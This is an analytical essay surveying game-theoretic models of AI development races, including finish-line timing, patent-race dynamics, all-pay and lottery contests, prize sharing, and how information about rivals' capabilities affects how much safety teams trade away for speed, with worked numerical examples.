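In most of the models so far, the game ends when somebody deploys advanced AI and the players collect their payoffs. The loser therefore gets no chance to catch up, and a player who breaks an agreement just before the end faces no retaliation, because there are no later rounds.

When players know which round is the last, cooperation can fail from the first round. Suppose two countries will play a prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. In the tenth round, neither can be punished later for racing, so both race. Both can foresee this, so neither loses anything by racing in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In Skyrms's repeated game, restraint could survive because the players never knew which round would be the last.

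### When the runner-up gives up

A race with a fixed finish line isn't always fierce. The step-by-step race for a prize worth 6, in which one step costs 1 and two steps at once cost 4, simplifies a 1985 model by Harris and Vickers. Osborne (2004) works through its other starting positions in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*. If both players are three steps from the line, the one who moves first takes a single step and the other never moves, so a head start of one turn decides the race.

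The follower gives up because, if it took a step, the leader would pay 4 to take its last two steps at once, and the follower would have spent its money for nothing. This threat requires the leader to be able to spend 5 in total, even though it spends only 3 to win when the follower gives up. If the leader could never spend more than 3, the follower would have a reason to stay in.

*Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) shows that a player can drive out a rival who is closer to the finish line by wanting the prize more, making progress more cheaply or being more patient.

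If AI worked like this, China would drop out once the United States was ahead, and the United States could then proceed as carefully as if it were alone. Instead, Chinese companies have kept building models despite being behind. One possible reason is uncertainty, which the 1985 model leaves out.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows when uncertainty can keep a trailing firm in the race. Suppose two firms would both lose money if both stayed in until one made the discovery. The firm with a slight head start will be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable even against a rival. The other firm foresees that it will have to quit then, so it quits now. This can happen even when the discovery is a matter of luck, as long as the follower can never become the favourite. If a lucky breakthrough could put the follower in front, it may stay in.

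Vickers analyzed a race of this kind. Each player chooses how hard to work, and working harder makes a player more likely to finish the current stage soon. The first to finish every stage wins. If the prize is worth 1, his figures imply the following results.

| Stages left | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Leader one, follower two | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% |
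| Leader one, follower three | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% |

The follower eases off but doesn't stop, and both players work hardest when they are level near the end. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) similarly found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap closes. If hurry is what makes AI dangerous, this supports Aschenbrenner's view that a neck-and-neck race is the worst kind.

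A firm that is behind may also carry on because another race will follow the one it is losing. Vickers models a series of patents in which the winner of each one starts the next with better technology. If the firms compete hard on price, the firm with lower costs wins every patent and pulls further ahead. If competition is milder and each improvement is modest, the firm that is behind can have more to gain from the next patent than the leader, and the lead keeps switching between firms. Removing the finish line therefore doesn't guarantee that leads will be short.

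### An end that nobody can date

Abraham and colleagues keep the finish line but make its date uncertain. In the repeated version of their model, AGI may arrive in any round, and its arrival ends the game with the payoffs of the one-shot version. Until then, each country earns an interim return every round from the AI it already has. This return is j if both countries stay at the baseline pace and m if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it earns k and the other earns n.

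In the earlier example, A is 10, B is 2, x is 0.25 and c is 1. When AGI arrives, a country that accelerated alone gets 7, whereas each gets 6 if both showed restraint. Suppose each country must choose one pace and keep to it until AGI arrives, which has probability a in any one round. Restraint is then the best reply to restraint only if j exceeds k by more than a/(1 − a).

| Chance of AGI in each round | Average number of rounds before the one in which AGI arrives | Interim advantage that restraint needs |
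|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 9 |

The more distant AGI seems, the smaller restraint's advantage needs to be, because the countries collect it more times. But restraint must still earn more than accelerating alone. It is easy to imagine restraint earning less, since a country that speeds up may have better AI to sell in the meantime.

Restraint becomes easier if the countries can respond to each other. Suppose both use Skyrms's trigger strategy: each stays at baseline until the other accelerates, then accelerates for good. To isolate the trigger's effect, assume all the interim returns are equal. Joint restraint is then worth 6 to each country and joint acceleration is worth 5. A country that cheats gets 7 if AGI arrives in that same round, but only 5 if it arrives later, because by then its rival has accelerated too. With a 10% chance of AGI in each round,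 cheating is worth 0.7 + 4.5 = 5.2, which is less than 6. Cheating is the better choice only when the chance is above 50%. The one-shot game is the extreme case, where the chance is 100% and cheating is worth 7.

Returns earned before AGI arrives can still undo this. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and an accelerating country earns 0.1 more per round than a restrained one. It collects that extra for nine rounds on average, and the total of 0.9 is more than the 0.8 it would otherwise lose by cheating. Abraham and colleagues emphasise the opposite case, in which restraint can last if AGI is unlikely enough in any one round and joint restraint earns more in the meantime than joint acceleration. A distant finish line therefore helps restraint only if racing doesn't earn much more before AGI arrives.

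The agreement also holds only if the chance of AGI stays low. The model keeps that chance fixed, though Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. Suppose both countries know that it will jump from 10% to 60% after a certain round and stay there. Cheating would pay from then on, so the agreement would collapse at that point whatever anyone had done before. The threat of collapse then couldn't deter cheating in the round before, and the agreement would unravel back to the beginning, as it did in the ten-round game. Two countries that agreed to hold back while AGI seemed remote might stop once both expected it soon.

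### A race against safety research

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models a race with no finish line. Both firms keep earning profits until a disaster happens. The danger begins when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. A firm that paces stays level with safety research.

When a firm races, its own progress makes its profit grow at rate α, and a racing rival makes that profit shrink at a smaller rate β. To keep the algebra short, suppose the rate of disaster is h a year whenever AI is ahead of safety research, however far ahead. The firms discount future profits at rate δ. Two firms that start level with each other and with safety research can then compare pacing together with racing together.

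- If both pace, profits grow at g(α − β) and disaster never happens. For each unit of current profit, the future is worth 1 / [δ − g(α − β)].
- If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the danger works like extra discounting. The future is worth 1 / [δ + h − (α − β)].
- Pacing is therefore worth more when h is greater than (1 − g)(α − β).

The discount rate drops out, leaving the danger on one side and the growth lost by pacing on the other. For example, let α = 30%, β = 20%, δ = 15% and g = 1/2.

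| Rate of disaster when ahead of safety research | Both pace | Both race | Which can last as an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 10 | 14.3 | Racing |
| 10% a year | 10 | 6.7 | Either |
| 20% a year | 10 | 4 | Pacing |

Joint pacing becomes the better outcome at 0.5 × (30% − 20%) = 5% a year. Fudenberg and Koh show that lasting joint pacing also becomes an equilibrium at this point. But racing remains an equilibrium up to a higher cutoff of (1 − g)α, which is 15% here.

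The cutoffs differ because a firm gains when its rival slows down. A firm that slows down to the speed of safety research loses half of its own 30% growth, or 15 percentage points. If its rival slows down too, the firm recovers half of the 20% it was losing to the rival's progress, or 10 points, so its net loss from joint pacing is only 5 points. A leader that slows down alone loses the full 15 points, so it would do so only to avoid a danger of more than 15% a year, and only until the rival caught up. A firm that is level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the danger depends on the most capable system.

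Between the cutoffs, the firms can sustain pacing with the same trigger strategy. Fudenberg and Koh find that, as long as the threat to race forever is credible, lasting pacing is possible exactly when both firms prefer it to joint racing. Players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint restraint but can't sustain it. The firms can if each notices at once when the other speeds up, because the one that speeds up then gains no real head start before its rival responds.

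Two firms that would have preferred to pace if they had started level with safety research may prefer to race once they are ahead of it. Suppose that the rate of disaster is 10% a year and both firms are already ahead. Before they could pace, they would have to pause until safety research caught up. During the pause, their profits would not grow, and the systems they had already built would still be dangerous. In the example, pausing for w years and then pacing is worth 4 + 6e^(−w/4), while racing is worth 6.7. Pausing is therefore worthwhile only if safety research would catch up within about 3.2 years. If it would take longer, both firms prefer to keep racing.

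Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain in this model. If g is 0.8 rather than 0.5, firms that pace give up less growth, and the cutoffs fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs speed up when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels part of the benefit. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing firms also speed up, but only as fast as safety research does.

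All of this assumes that profits grow smoothly with capability. If one firm could shut the other out by reaching a certain level of AI, a leader close to that level could get there before the other firm could punish it, so the threat of an endless race would not deter the leader.

### Does AI have a finish line?

America's AI Action Plan compares the competition over AI to the space race, which ended, at least for the public, when astronauts landed on the Moon. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) reply that AI has no such moment. They describe military AI as a continuing buildup of dangerous capabilities, and they expect any lead to be brief because knowledge about AI leaks.

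Arbel and Tokson's main example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. OpenAI said little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. They also point to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If leading developers inevitably teach their rivals, racing ahead may speed up the competition more than it increases the leader's advantage.

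Four months is a short lead, but the figure comes from one case. It measures how long DeepSeek took to respond to a model OpenAI had already released, so it may understate DeepSeek's distance from whatever OpenAI was still developing. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips, have lasted for decades. They think AI is different because those leads depend on factories and hands-on manufacturing knowledge, while AI advances spread through papers and departing researchers. But AI also runs on advanced chips, so a lead in computing power could outlast a lead in algorithms. Arbel and Tokson also suggest that a sustainable lead might come from chips, data centres and power.

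In the Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that electricity, cars and computers made some people rich but didn't let the first country to develop them dominate the rest. Every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different, because a country either had them or didn't. In most scenarios, he expects AI to be more like the first three. A country two years behind would have slightly worse AI, much as America's rivals had slightly worse planes after America invented the stealth bomber.

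Alexander accepted that AI would have a finish line if it could improve itself fast enough. In such a "fast takeoff," a country six months behind its rival could find that the rival had gained fusion power and starships overnight. He was sceptical of this because computing power so often limited progress. But he was writing before GPT-5, and by September 2026 Amodei was reporting that AI had begun to help build its successors.

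Arbel and Tokson argue that AI self-improvement would bring a lasting advantage only if growth were exponential, and they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent that. Suppose one country is six months ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable. If growth then levels off, the rival reaches the same level six months later. The speed of DeepSeek's response therefore can't show whether a future lead would be decisive, because even a four-month lead could be if progress became fast enough.

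Even a 64-fold advantage would be temporary unless the leader used it to stop its rival from catching up. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks supporters of racing what they would do with a year of supremacy. The leader could sabotage Chinese AI projects by hacking them, seek approval for air strikes, share the technology with China to buy it off, or enjoy the economic growth until China also had AGI. Gwern doubts that a government would carry out the harsher plans, and the milder ones wouldn't preserve the lead.

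The atomic bomb is the closest precedent. The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949. John von Neumann's idea of bombing Moscow was never going to be carried out, but Gwern notes that it could, at least in theory, have preserved that monopoly. Arbel and Tokson similarly conclude that a lasting military victory would mean conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation.

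Someone who expects AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage could answer that superintelligence might find a way to disarm a rival without war. Gwern calls it unserious to rely on asking the AI for a plan, since the government may be unwilling to carry out any plan that would work. This objection assumes people can already think of every workable plan, which is doubtful if the AI is far more capable than they are. Still, a government that races for a permanent advantage is betting that such a plan exists and that it would be willing to carry it out.

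A country can have reason to race even if it isn't sure that AI has a finish line. In the one-shot RAND example, the better chance of coming first was worth 2 to a country that accelerated alone, but only 0.75 if the runner-up could soon catch up. If the shared danger c is 1, accelerating is dominant for any country that thinks a finish line is more than 20% likely.

Alexander objects that a race with a finish line would also be more dangerous. Everyone he knows who believes in fast takeoffs also expects them to end in disaster, because nobody would have time to correct an AI that rewrote itself many times in one night. If c is 3 with a finish line and 1 without one, accelerating alone loses more than it gains in both cases, so accelerating is never dominant, however likely the finish line is.

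His objection is weaker if the takeoff lasts for months, because the leader might then gain a decisive advantage and still have some time for testing. The case for racing to a finish line is strongest at these intermediate speeds, where progress is too fast for the rival to catch up but slow enough for the leader to keep control of its AI.

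## What changes if the prize can be shared?

The argument for racing usually assumes that whoever finishes first takes everything. The same assumption supports the claim that AI companies will rationally spend as much on trying to win the prize as it is worth. This claim comes from the all-pay auction, and it fails if the companies are unequal, if the bigger spender can lose, or if the loser gets a share.

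### Spending the whole prize

Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, worked out the equilibria of an all-pay auction in which the bidders know what the prize is worth to each other. If two companies both value it at 100, no fixed pair of bids can be an equilibrium. If one company bids 60, the other does best to bid slightly more, and the first would then have done better to bid higher still or nothing. If one bids 100, the other does best to bid nothing, but then the first could have won with a tiny bid.

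The companies therefore randomize, and in equilibrium each is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 100. Against such a rival, a bid of 30 wins 30% of the time, so it brings in 30 on average and costs 30. Every other bid up to 100 also breaks even on average, so each company expects a profit of zero. Each bids 50 on average, so together they spend an average of 100, the full value of the prize, and in half of all contests they spend more.

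Adding a third company that values the prize equally doesn't raise total spending, which still averages 100. In one equilibrium, the third company never bids.

The total changes a great deal when the companies are unequal. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to one company and 50 to the other. The weaker company never bids above 50, so the stronger one has no reason to bid more than that. In equilibrium, the stronger company bids anything from 0 to 50 with equal likelihood. The weaker one stays out half the time and otherwise bids in the same way. Baye and colleagues point out that a difference in value can also stand for a difference in ability, since a company that makes progress more cheaply will pay more for a chance to win.

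The stronger company spends 25 on average and the weaker one 12.5, for a total of 37.5. The stronger company wins three times out of four and has an expected profit of 50, while the weaker one's is still zero. If the prize had been worth 50 to both, they would have spent 50 in total, so doubling its value to one company reduces total spending by discouraging the other.

A second follower can reduce spending further. If the prize is worth 100 to one company and 50 to each of two others, the formulas that Baye and colleagues give imply total spending of 37.5 if only one follower ever bids, and about 36 if both do.

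These results hold only if each company knows exactly what the prize is worth to its rival. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, finds that when bidders don't know each other's values, giving one of two equal bidders a slight advantage makes both spend more.

### When the bigger spender can lose

Under Tullock's rule, with everything else the same, a company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as in a lottery. A company that spends x against a rival's y has an expected profit of 100x/(x + y) − x. Another unit of spending raises its expected winnings by 100y/(x + y)², so it should stop spending more when that gain falls to 1. Two equal companies therefore spend only 25 each.

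They now spend 50 in total instead of 100, and each expects a profit of 25. In the all-pay auction, a tiny increase in a bid can turn a sure loss into a sure win, so bidders always have a reason to bid slightly more, whereas in the lottery the same increase hardly changes the odds.

| Value of the prize to each company | Total spending if the highest bid wins | Total spending if chances match spending |
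|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 100 and 50 | 37.5 | 33.3 |

The rule matters much less when the companies are unequal. An analyst who expects AI companies to spend the whole prize therefore needs to show both that the biggest spender is certain to win and that the companies are evenly matched.

The claim comes closer to holding when more companies compete. Under the lottery rule, n equal companies together spend (n − 1)/n of the prize's value, which is two thirds for three companies and 80% for five. Competition among many companies can therefore waste most of the prize even when luck plays a large part in who wins.

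### What the loser gets

In *Multiple Equilibria in Tullock Contests*, Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2011) study a lottery contest in which the loser also gets something. In the simplest case, two equal companies each spend a quarter of the difference between the winner's prize and the loser's. If 100 is divided as 70 for the winner and 30 for the loser, both companies are sure of at least 30 and compete only for the other 40. Each then spends 10, rather than the 25 it would spend if the winner took everything. Under the all-pay rule, each would spend 20 on average rather than 50. Tan's proposal to share the prize from AGI works the same way.

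Sharing reduces spending here because the loser gets its 30 however little it spends. Suppose instead that the companies divide the 100 in proportion to what they spend, as they might divide a market. A company that spends x while its rival spends y now receives 100x/(x + y) for certain, which was its average winnings in the lottery. This makes the result less risky, but a company that cares only about its average return still spends 25, as it did in the lottery.

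With three or more companies, it also matters whether anyone gets nothing. Allison, Lepore and Shafran (2016), in *Prize Scarcity and Bidding Behavior in All-Pay Contests with Multiple Prizes*, explain that splitting one prize into two equal ones doesn't change expected spending when three equal bidders compete under the all-pay rule. One bidder still gets nothing, and the bidders' efforts to avoid that use up the whole gain. If the prizes were instead 40, 30 and 30, the bidders would compete only for the extra 10 and spend 10 in total.

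Allison and colleagues also tested the two-prize contest with students in California. The theory predicted average total spending of 800 tokens in both of their three-person contests. Groups competing for a single prize of 800 spent 1,022 on average, while groups competing for two prizes of 400 spent 616. With six people and two prizes of 800, one in three people again won, and groups again overspent. The students seem to have responded to how scarce the prizes were, which shouldn't affect the total under the theory.

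### A second prize that companies have to earn

A second prize can also make companies spend more. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, model teams that compete for AGI and lose whatever they invest. The winner's prize is worth 1. If team i invests xᵢ, its chance of winning is

aᵢxᵢ / (bᵢ + total investment).

Here aᵢ is the best chance team i's technology could give it, and bᵢ measures how difficult the research is. Every team could fail, because AGI may be too hard for all of them. Naudé and Dimitri call their model an all-pay contest because losers pay too, but the biggest spender isn't certain to win.

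They also assume that each team tries to maximize its chance of winning rather than its profit, and will keep investing as long as it doesn't expect a loss. If each unit of investment costs cᵢ, a team will invest only while total investment is below aᵢ/cᵢ − bᵢ. The team with the highest limit invests up to that limit, so any team with a lower limit would expect a loss if it entered.

For example, suppose a is 0.4 for the leader and 0.3 for the follower, while b is 1 and c is 0.1 for both. The leader's limit is then 3 and the follower's is 2. The leader invests 3, so the follower stays out. Naudé and Dimitri conclude that few teams will ever compete seriously for AGI.

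That conclusion depends on the leader being willing to give up all its expected profit. If the leader maximized profit instead, it would invest less and leave room for the follower.

| | Leader invests | Follower invests | Chance that someone builds AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both try to win | 3 | 0 | 30% |
| Leader maximizes profit | 0.75 | 1.25 | 22.5% |
| Both try to win, with an intermediate prize | 5 | 0 | 33% |

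The last row adds a prize for advanced AI that falls short of AGI. It is worth 0.4, and each team's best chance of getting it is 50%. A team that aims for AGI may earn something even if it fails, so investing becomes more attractive and the leader's limit rises from 3 to 5. The loser's 30 in the earlier example had the opposite effect because the loser would have received it without investing. A government that wants to use a second prize to slow a race therefore has to consider what companies would do to get it.

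Naudé and Dimitri favour intermediate prizes, which governments could offer by buying safer AI, because they expect the extra investment to improve quality. Their equations can't support this expectation, because the only kind of investment they include makes AGI more likely but no safer. Naudé and Dimitri acknowledge that the prize would make public control more urgent. They also propose taxing the winner more heavily the more dangerous its AGI is. In the example, a 50% tax lowers the leader's limit from 3 to 1, and a tax of 75% or more keeps the leader out.

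### More companies and more speed

Companies can spend on safety as well as speed, so their total spending is a poor measure of danger. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each firm divides limited resources between the two. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays arrival. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms shift some from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. In the all-pay auction, a third equal bidder left total spending unchanged, but in this model an extra competitor does harm even if total spending stays the same.

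Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but its effect on danger depends on the number of firms. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that when there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can do more safety work while also developing faster. When there are many firms, the same resources increase the danger. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry with few firms. Wioletta Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

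She and her colleagues also see a role for a public AI project that puts safety before speed. They find that if one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may likewise support regulation, since common limits would reduce the pressure to cut corners.

### How much of the race comes from the prize?

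Gan tries to measure how much of the hurry comes from competition for a prize. In his model, three labs divide their computing power between capability research and other uses during a "takeoff period". This period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The lab that wins commercial leadership gets a prize, but every lab keeps its own business unless there is a catastrophe. In the main scenario, the winner ends up with four times as much as each loser.

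Arriving first improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals, who are level with each other, wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. Gan's results change sharply when he varies the share of the labs' total value that goes into the prize.

| Share of total value in the prize | Winner's total, as a multiple of a loser's | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
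|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 8% | 49% |
| 50% | 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 10 | 95% | 81% |

In this model, sharing more of the prize slows the race a great deal but still leaves an even chance of catastrophe. That is partly because each lab gives the shared danger less than full weight, even when it gains nothing by going faster.

Gan combines these incentives into a hurdle, the amount of danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. In the main scenario, arriving a month sooner is worth 0.25% to a lab because it gets its money earlier, and another 2.5% because it is more likely to win. A lab that delays alone removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove by delaying together, so it slows down only if a joint delay would lower the total danger by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, the hurdle would be only 0.25%, because no lab could gain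 on the others and the labs would weigh the full reduction in danger.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 75% |
| Speed no longer helps win the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Moving from a race to a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91% of the total drop. If the labs first count all the danger they add, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total drop. The order matters because the two incentives multiply each other, so a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to the prize as one that counts all of it. Gan averages the two shares to get 65%.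 If the chance of catastrophe from racing is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%.

These percentages don't show that real labs are racing for the prize. Gan assumes that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability, then sets the value of a head start high enough to produce that figure. If labs actually hurry because they think the danger is small, their hurry still appears in the model as an effect of the contest. In the model, labs that expected a full-speed race to carry less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe would spend at least 50% on capability even if speed had no effect on who won.

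The White House accord, which Gan uses as a policy case, is voluntary and has no penalties. It doesn't limit the labs' speed, so the hurdle in the model remains 8.3%.

A single lab's restraint wouldn't achieve much either. If one lab cut its capability research to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule, the other two would reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would bring. This is less encouraging than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result on commitment, although rivals slow down in both models.

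The common rule in Gan's table is close to a pause on capability research and would stretch the takeoff period from 18 to 69 months. If the labs would accept no more than a year's delay, the best common rule would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

Sharing the technology could slow the labs as much as a common rule would. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up all three equally. A lab deciding whether to go faster would then face the same trade-off as the whole industry. Gan warns that real releases come late, leave some research private and also reach foreign rivals.

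### How has AI's prize been divided so far?

No AI company has taken the whole prize so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all earn money from competing models, and five of the six companies that signed the accord develop such models. That number roughly fits Naudé and Dimitri's 2018 estimate that at most about half a dozen teams could seriously compete for AGI. But their evidence was that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning. Of those three, only Google signed the accord, and Anthropic did not exist in 2018.

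Companies such as DeepSeek have kept competing despite being some months behind the leaders. In the all-pay auction with values of 100 and 50, the follower stays out half the time and expects no profit when it competes. Persistent followers are easier to explain if coming second is profitable, or if they still have a reasonable chance of coming first.

Companies may still have reason to hurry when they can share the market. If each company's share depends on how much it invests, it has the same reason to spend as it would if that share were its chance of winning the whole market. The pressure to hurry depends on how much a company would still earn if it slowed down, and we can't tell that from the fact that several companies have revenue.

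Investment figures can't settle the question either, because nobody knows what the prize is worth. Naudé and Dimitri cite a rise in worldwide investment in AI start-ups from $1.74 billion in 2013 to $15.4 billion in 2017, and companies have spent far more since. But two companies that spend 100 between them use up all of a prize worth 100 and only half of a prize worth 200. Much of the money also goes into data centres, which a company can keep using or sell if it loses, whereas a losing bid in an all-pay auction is gone.

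Someone who expects superintelligence could accept all this evidence and reply that it concerns the wrong prize. Several companies may be able to share the market for chatbots and coding tools, while the first superintelligence might let its owner stop anyone else from building one. On this view, today's revenue is like Naudé and Dimitri's intermediate prize. Companies earn it on the way to something larger, so it gives them more reason to invest.

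Even a small chance of such a prize can outweigh a long record of sharing. Suppose two equal companies divide a market worth 100. Each is sure of 40, and they compete for the remaining 20 under the lottery rule, so each spends 5. If there is also a 1% chance that the contest is really for an undivided prize worth 10,000, the expected value of what they are competing for rises from 20 to about 120, and each spends about 30.

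Both companies would also gain from agreeing in advance to share the larger prize. But a promise to share reduces spending only if each company expects the winner to honor it. Companies in the same country could exchange stock before the race ended and rely on the courts to enforce their ownership rights. Two rival governments have no court to enforce such a deal, and if one gained a decisive military advantage, the other could not force it to share.

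## Is a race safer when rivals know where they stand?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), one of the earliest formal models of an AI race, found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. This conflicts with the usual call for more openness from people who propose cooperation. They want openness because rivals have to know something about each other to share a prize or slow down together. A journal published the paper in 2016, and later models have built on it.

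### Trading safety for speed

In the model, each team starts with a random capability between 0 and µ. It then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

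A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is "enmity". At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping all its precautions. If µ is 4, the strongest possible team leads the weakest by four times that amount. If µ is 0.5, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by dropping its precautions, unless the strongest cuts corners too.

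Suppose that two teams know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the laggard, while losing is worth s(1 − e). The laggard therefore lets the leader win if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap Δ is at least e.

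For example, if e is 1 and the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.25, the gap is 0.25, so the leader's safety level is 25% and the chance of disaster is 75%. If the leader tried to be 30% safe, its score would fall to 1.2, and the laggard could win by abandoning all precautions. If e were 0.5, the laggard would have less reason to risk disaster, and the leader could be 50% safe. If the teams were equally capable, neither would take any precautions, and disaster would be certain.

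Armstrong and colleagues compare this with two cases in which teams know less. If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team expects to win anyway, so it takes more care. With two teams, each chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1 + e, up to a maximum of 1.

If teams don't know even their own capability, they all choose the same safety level. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when s is µ/(2e). Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were nearly this uninformed, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

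Their formulas give these average chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but a lab can hardly avoid learning what its own models can do, so the last two columns are the more useful comparison. When enmity is at its maximum, learning the rival's capability raises the risk or leaves it unchanged, but the last row shows that it can lower the risk when enmity is lower and capability matters less. The original paper therefore doesn't show that openness between rivals is always harmful.

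Learning about a rival can raise or lower the risk because there are two kinds of news. Let µ be 2 and e be 1.

| Capabilities | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.8 | 10% | 100% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 20% | 0% |

Two strong teams are both fairly careful when neither knows the other's strength, but they abandon all precautions once they learn that they are evenly matched. A strong team that learns its rival is far behind can be completely safe and still win.

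As µ grows, the chance of a very risky winner falls more slowly when both teams' capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. If each team knows only its own capability, a very risky winner has to be weak, and its rival weaker still. If both capabilities are public, the teams only have to be close in capability. Doubling a large µ roughly halves the chance of a close race but cuts the chance that both teams are weak to a quarter.

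Adding teams can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether capabilities are public. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 10% to 22% if all capabilities are public, because the top two are more likely to be close. If each team knows only its own capability, the same change lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because it is unlikely that all five are weak.

### When the better team can lose

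In this model, the team with the higher score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A team that leads by d points wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, each team has an even chance. As m grows, the leading team's chance of winning approaches 1, as in the original model.

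If one of two level teams cuts its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning instead of losing is again worth se. The loss from lower safety is again ε/2. Both teams therefore choose a safety level of 2/(me), or complete safety if that is more than 1. The same equations can be solved numerically for teams with a known gap. With e = 1, they give the following risks.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 ahead | Risk if the teams are level | Risk if one is 0.5 ahead |
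|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 8% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 73% | 80% | 58% |
| No luck | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Luck matters most when teams are evenly matched. If cutting corners barely improves the odds of winning, a team that knows it is evenly matched with its rivals has little reason to take the risk.

Emery-Xu and colleagues then average over all the capabilities that two teams might have. With e at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, making capabilities public is safer than keeping them private when m is below 6, and more dangerous when m is above 6. When m is 6, a team that is level with its rival could raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 65% by giving up a tenth of complete safety, so making capabilities public is more dangerous only if cutting corners helps more than that.

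The result reverses because the main source of risk depends on whether capabilities are public. If they are public, most of the risk comes from close races, and evenly matched teams quickly become more careful when decisiveness falls a little. If they are private, the risk comes mainly from teams that know they are weak and suspect they are behind, and these teams respond more slowly to a fall in decisiveness.

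Openness may add little risk even when the better team always wins. At these values of e and µ, the original formulas give an average risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private.

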